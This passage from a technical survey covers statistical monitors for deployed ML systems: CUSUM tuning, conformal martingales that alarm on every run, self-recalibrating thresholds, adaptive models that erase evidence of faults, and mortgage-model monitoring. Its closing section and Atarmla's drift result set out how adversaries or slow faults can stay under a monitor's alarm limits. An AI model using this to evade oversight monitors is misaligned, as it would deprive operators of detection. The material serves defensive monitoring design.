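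### A healthy rate known only within a range

The healthy rate may be uncertain or vary. The usual approach is to estimate it from a healthy sample, but Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, notes that such procedures are very sensitive to errors in the estimate. Mei instead has the operator set the longest acceptable delay for a given fault, then aims to make false alarms as rare as possible for every healthy rate in an acceptable range.

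If only the worst healthy rate matters, the best test is a CUSUM designed for the highest healthy rate in the range. A test's smallest mean time to false alarm over the range cannot exceed its mean time at the highest rate, which this CUSUM makes as large as possible. Mei shows that comparing the fault with whichever healthy rate best fits the data gives the same CUSUM.

Mei also constructed a rule that is nearly optimal at every rate in the range. It raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence against every possible healthy rate, and it requires more evidence against the lower rates, which are easier to rule out. This would help little with the camera, whose healthy rate is 1.03% by day and 5% at night. A CUSUM designed for the night rate and the weight corruption, with a threshold of 13.8 nats, already averages more than ten billion daytime inferences before a false alarm. The operator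 would rather have faster detection by day, which requires the monitor to take the time of day as an input, much as the risk-adjusted charts for surgery use each patient's risk.

### Forecast monitors that alarmed in every run

Sometimes the range is unknown as well. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how often a monitor with a theoretical 5% lifetime limit raises an alarm on real data. They applied three large pretrained forecasting models to five data streams, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. A small filter corrected the forecasts after each outcome, and a conformal martingale monitored the filter's errors. Each alarm made the filter adapt faster.

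Han and Qu ran three versions of the system on each combination of model and stream, with three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. All 135 produced an alarm, whereas at most about seven should have if the errors had met the martingale's assumption that their order carries no information. In the full version, half of the first alarms came within 460 steps, in streams thousands of steps long.

The 135 runs use only five streams, so they are not independent trials. Some of the alarms may also have been correct. Han and Qu call the streams clean because they added no corrupted labels, but they do not claim that the streams were stable, and electricity use may really have changed. Even so, an alarm in every run is useless to an operator who wants to hear only about faults.

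Two control experiments help locate the cause. When Han and Qu fed the martingale independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so the implementation was sound. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with a fixed pattern and independent noise. Although the data never drifted, all 60 runs produced alarms, the first of them within 67 steps. The system itself had created the dependence. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, and the filter learns from the same errors that the monitor reads. The experiment doesn't show whether the overlap or the shared errors mattered more.

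Han and Qu also replayed the same p-values through e-detectors, which alarmed in all 135 runs too, even at a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, while its guarantee would allow about one to five. Changing the detector can't help when healthy observations already look like evidence of a change.

Repeated alarms also did damage during one disturbance in the weather stream. They kept the filter adapting at high speed, and for one model the error rose to about 12 times that of a filter without a monitor. For the other two models, the filter diverged in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the divergence to a partial reset of the filter, which is one part of the response to an alarm.

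They recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee publish the number of alarms on clean data and a control test of the deployed monitor. Their own results favor a control that runs the entire system on stable data, since that test exposed the fault, whereas this monitor would have passed the test with independent scores.

### Thresholds that follow the data

If the baseline keeps moving, an obvious reply is to let the check recalibrate itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, worked out what this costs. The check flags an inference when its score exceeds a threshold $q$. After each flag the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, and after each unflagged inference it falls by $\eta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the intended flag rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up these steps over $T$ inferences gives

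$$\text{number of flags} - \alpha T = \frac{q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{start}}}{\eta}.$$

As long as the threshold stays bounded, the long-run flag rate is therefore $\alpha$ for any data, whether the system is healthy or faulty.

Suppose a fault suddenly and permanently raises all the scores by $\delta$. The threshold climbs until it is $\delta$ higher than it would have been. By the equation, the fault produces about $\delta/\eta$ extra flags in total, and then the flag rate returns to $\alpha$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a fault of three standard deviations, that is about 60 extra flags. A CUSUM can detect this burst if it is sensitive enough, but after the burst the flags provide no further evidence of the fault.

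A gradual fault is harder to detect. If the scores rise by $c$ per inference, the threshold follows, and the flag rate settles at $\alpha + c/\eta$ however large the fault has become. With an intended flag rate of 10% and a CUSUM reference rate of 20%, the sum rises on average only if $c$ exceeds 0.005 standard deviations per inference. At 30 inferences a second, a fault just below that speed could move the scores by 540 standard deviations in an hour.

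In Atarmla's simulations, a sudden fault of four standard deviations briefly raised the flag rate to 26%. A gradual fault that grew to eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

A later test on the flags can recover some of the lost sensitivity. Each flag raises the threshold and makes the next flag less likely, so the flag rate varies less than it would if flags were independent. Over 800 inferences, its standard deviation is 0.40 percentage points rather than 1.06. Atarmla compared a detector that used the correct standard deviation with one that assumed independence. Neither raised a false alarm. When a slow drift added 1.2 percentage points to the flag rate, the detector with the correct standard deviation detected it in all 40 runs. The one that assumed independence was too strict and detected it in none.

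Atarmla proves a second limit, which better calibration cannot remove. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-alarm probability at or below a set level under every harmless drift of up to $v$ per inference. A fault that only moves the scores, by at most $v$ per inference, produces exactly the same data as a harmless drift, so its chance of triggering an alarm can't exceed that level. This holds for every test, including those based on e-processes.

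Atarmla extends this to faults of up to $2v$. A fault moving up at $2v$ while a harmless drift moves down at $v$ produces the same data as a harmless drift moving up at $v$. Faults faster than $v$ are hidden only if a harmless drift opposes them, so Atarmla's use of "invisible" for the whole class is too strong under ordinary conditions.

The equation suggests recording the threshold as a precaution. The extra flags that never appear correspond to movement of the threshold, so an operator can use the record to see how far the scores have shifted since the last inspection. The record cannot show whether the shift is harmless, but a fixed limit on the shift would at least prompt someone to look.

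### Models that repair themselves before the alarm

A model that keeps learning can erase the evidence in a similar way. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that receive the correct answer after each prediction, while a CUSUM counts their errors. Their main example is an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from each new data point and replaces trees whose errors increase.

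After a change in the data, the error rate jumps by $\Delta e$ and then falls as the forest learns. If it takes $W$ predictions to return to normal, the CUSUM gathers only about $(\Delta e - \delta)W$ units of evidence, where $\delta$ is its tolerance. Minato and colleagues prove that the CUSUM misses the change with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if its threshold is at least

$$s_0 + (\Delta e-\delta)W + \sqrt{\frac{W}{2}\ln\frac{W}{\varepsilon}},$$

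where $s_0$ is the sum when the change occurs. For example, suppose the error rate jumps by 50 percentage points but the forest recovers within 30 predictions. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a sum that starts at zero, a threshold of 25 misses at least 95% of such changes.

Larger changes can therefore be harder to detect, because the forest reacts to them faster. In the experiments, CUSUM with a threshold of 25 detected none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. With a threshold of 50, it detected fewer than 1% of the changes at every size. With a threshold of 8, it detected nearly all changes above 15 points, but this threshold causes too many false alarms when the classifier also makes errors in normal operation.

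Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the erased errors, and the first tree replacement accounted for less than 1%. Even so, in one setting, permitting that replacement reduced detection from 49 runs in 100 to 18, because the sum was so often just below the threshold.

Adaptation can also produce false alarms. In a stream of insect-sensor data with a single real change, the CUSUM-type monitor raised 86 alarms on the adaptive forest and 7 on a simple tree. New trees start with little training, and their early mistakes can look like a change in the data.

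Minato and colleagues' remedy is to monitor a forest that has no internal mechanism for detecting and responding to change. On simulated financial series, the monitor detected 913 of 1,080 changes with this forest and none with the adaptive forest. After the largest change, however, the non-adaptive forest's accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's. An operator can avoid that loss by using the adaptive forest for predictions and the other only for monitoring.

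Only tests that need errors to persist have this problem. ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of a window, detected 1,063 of the same 1,080 changes when monitoring the adaptive forest. These series had no errors before the change, which made that comparison unusually easy. Whether a missed alarm matters depends on the purpose of the monitor. If the forest has recovered, its predictions are sound again, but a bank may still want to know that its customers or fraudsters have changed.

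### Which loans, given how many

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, found a way to tolerate one kind of movement without tolerating every slow change. The paper studies a model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so total early repayments rise above the prediction. If the model still ranks borrowers correctly, the bank only needs to adjust the overall level, but it needs to review the model if the ranking is no longer useful.

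Xu assumes that the true log-odds of early repayment for a loan with predicted log-odds $\theta$ are $A_t + \beta_t\theta$ in month $t$. $A_t$ is the month's level, which moves with interest rates, and $\beta_t$ measures how strongly the model's scores still relate to the outcome. Take two loans, and suppose exactly one is repaid early. The probability that it is the first is

$$\frac{e^{A_t+\beta_t\theta_1}}{e^{A_t+\beta_t\theta_1}+e^{A_t+\beta_t\theta_2}} = \frac{e^{\beta_t\theta_1}}{e^{\beta_t\theta_1}+e^{\beta_t\theta_2}}.$$

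If the model gave the two loans probabilities of 20% and 5%, and only one was repaid, it should be the first 83% of the time when $\beta_t = 1$ and 69% of the time when $\beta_t = 0.5$. A refinancing wave that triples every loan's odds changes neither figure, because the level cancels.

The same cancellation works for thousands of loans if the monitor conditions on the month's total number of repayments. Each month, the monitor computes a likelihood ratio for a fall in $\beta_t$ and multiplies it into a running product. If $\beta_t$ never falls below a chosen boundary, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the monthly level moves.

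Xu tested this on mortgages from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage finance company, with 20,000 loans in each monthly sample. Xu did not use the data from January 2016 to August 2025 in the design. A separate monitor for the level crossed its threshold in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The product for $\beta_t$ stayed below its threshold for both models. According to these results, the bank should have adjusted the level and kept the models.

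A more sensitive rule for detecting any change in $\beta_t$ signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. Its proven mean time to false alarm is 20 months, which would allow several false alarms in 116 months. But in simulations with $\beta_t$ held constant at the originally estimated value, it raised a false alarm in 2% to 4% of 116-month runs. Nobody knows the true value of $\beta_t$ in the real data, so it's unclear whether either alarm was correct.

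The guarantee still requires loans to be independent, given the past and the month's level. If a flood or a factory closure affected many similar borrowers in one month, the monitor could raise an alarm even though the model had not changed. The monitor also cannot detect a fault that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so Xu runs the level monitor beside it.

The idea could carry over to a fleet of similar cameras. Suppose ten healthy cameras each take a picture at the same moment and exactly one picture triggers a flag. Each camera is equally likely to be the source, by day or by night. If one camera has a fault that multiplies its odds of a flag by 15, as unfamiliar images do, its share rises from 10% to 63%. The same fault in all ten cameras would leave each share at 10%.

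### Attackers who know the rule

Most of the delay figures so far depend on flags occurring at random during a fault. An attacker may be able to influence when they occur, so it is useful to know what the absence of an alarm proves without a probability model.

Take the CUSUM with scores of +4 and −1 and a threshold of 14, and consider any stretch of $m$ inferences containing $F$ flags. The flags add $4F$ and the unflagged inferences subtract $m-F$. The sum starts at zero or above, and resets to zero can only make it larger, so it ends at $5F - m$ or higher. If there was no alarm, this is less than 14, and therefore

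$$F < \frac{m+14}{5}.$$

That allows about 518,000 flags a day, while a healthy system produces about 26,700. A CUSUM that stays silent shows only that the flag rate over a long period was not appreciably above the reference rate. Below that rate, even random flags can continue for a long time without raising an alarm. This CUSUM takes five hours on average to raise an alarm at a flag rate of 2%, nearly twice the healthy rate, and about six and a half minutes at 5%.

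The bound also helps the defender, because it holds for every sequence of flags. An operator who knows how many flagged inferences a day are tolerable can choose the reference rate accordingly. The CUSUM with scores of +19 and −1 and a threshold of 95 lowers the daily limit to about 130,000, but its false-alarm rate is more sensitive to errors in the healthy rate.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that a monitor that uses a mixture of alternatives and shuts the system down permanently after an alarm limits the cumulative excess of events over a chosen reference rate to roughly the square root of the number of trials. If the reference rate is fixed above the healthy rate, the permitted excess over the healthy rate still grows in proportion to time.

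Adding a second test that measures something different can further limit what an attacker can do undetected. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) monitors the difference between a vehicle's sensor readings and the values predicted from its motion. A CUSUM limits the size of these differences, and a second cumulative test records only whether a measure of the difference is above or below a reference value, such as its normal median. On a healthy system the two outcomes are then equally likely, and a sum of +1s and −1s with a floor at zero reaches 3 about once every 12 readings. If the sum reaches 3 more or less often than that, the readings are no longer behaving randomly, even when each one is within its normal range. Bonczek and Bezzo tested the combination in simulations of an unmanned ground vehicle.

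Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, assumes that some software agents in a group know the CUSUM's threshold. In simulations with up to 10% hostile agents, the median delay in detecting violations was 71 steps, and a quarter of the delays exceeded 177 steps. Detection triggered corrective measures, such as changed rewards, which lowered the share of compromised interactions by a median of 12% compared with agents trained without the monitor. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that this share eventually stays below some value less than 100%.

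No rule helps much against an attack that barely changes the flag rate. TERMon's flag rate on the simple one-step attack was 1.3%, and at that rate even an ideally tuned CUSUM would need tens of thousands of inferences to raise an alarm.
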